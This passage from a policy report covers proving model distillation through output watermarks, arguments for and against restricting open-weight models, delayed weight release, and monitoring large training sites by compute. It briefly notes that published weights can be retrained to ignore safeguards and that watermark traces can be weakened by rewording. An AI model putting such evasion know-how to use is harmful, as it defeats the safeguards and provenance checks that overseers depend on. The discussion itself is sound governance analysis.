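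Distillation is harder to prove. A DNA test can link a snake to its parents, but a distilled model need not contain any of the original's weights. One option is to watermark the original model's output by slightly biasing its choice of words in a secret pattern. Researchers at Meta found in 2024 that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a trace of the pattern, which they could detect even when only 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked. A rival could weaken the trace by rewording the original model's answers before training on them.

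An innocent developer might also pick up the trace, because people post AI answers online and developers train on web pages. For the same reason, a rival's chatbot giving its name as Claude proves little. Account records together with a strong watermark would be better evidence than either alone. But if the rival has already published its weights, proof of copying won't get them back.

### Should governments restrict open-weight models?

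The main argument for restricting open release is that a developer cannot undo it. Anthropic blocked the Amazon technique for every user of Fable within three weeks. If it had published the weights, users could have kept the old version, and people with modest skills could have trained the model to ignore its safeguards. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work if they are applied at the right chokepoints, and only there.

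Open models also have large benefits. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can examine how it works, and small companies can adapt it cheaply. No government can switch off an open model overnight, which may have become more important to foreign customers since June 2026.

American restrictions might also achieve little on their own. Most people want a useful answer and don't care which model gives it. Chinese developers publish strong open-weight models, so foreign users could switch to those, much as Japanese collectors switched to other water bugs. RANE warns that limits on American models could help Chinese competitors sell theirs abroad.

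American law is another obstacle. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Courts have not settled whether weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include free speech protections however they decide.

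Whether a government stops the release of an open model should depend on how much the model adds to what people can already download. The government has a strong case for stopping the first open model that could carry out serious cyberattacks without expert help, but if three similar models are already available, stopping a fourth mostly hurts its developer and users. Anthropic's finding that weaker models could repeat the Amazon results supports the same argument about hosted access.

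Delaying the release of a model's weights may be more realistic than banning it. The developer could offer only hosted access for the first six months, while software companies use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products, and then publish the weights. This helps only if foreign developers are at least six months behind. It also works better against attacks on software, which companies can repair, than against biological weapons.

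### Large computing sites

Governments can also control the computers that models need, though this works much better for training a model than for running one. A server with eight H200s has about 1,130 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a one-terabyte model. A thief could therefore run stolen weights on a single server, though not for millions of customers. An inspector is unlikely to find one server in an ordinary office.

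Training a powerful model from scratch takes far more equipment. At the speed assumed earlier, reaching 10²⁵ operations in a month takes about 10,000 H100s. Officials can find a site of that size and ask who is using it. Under the American limit on renting chips to Chinese companies, about 758 H100s at one data centre, the same training would take just over a year.

Better algorithms weaken these controls, just as they weaken a threshold for weights. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) responded to Anthropic's figures by asking whether sites too small to monitor might already be able to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had said only that "most" of its models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

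Nesov's point makes the problem less immediate but doesn't remove it. If the computation needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10,000 H100s one month to train today could be matched three years from now by one trained on about 370 H100s in the same time. A government that wanted to keep monitoring every site able to train such a model would have to inspect university laboratories and medium-sized companies as well as the largest data centres.
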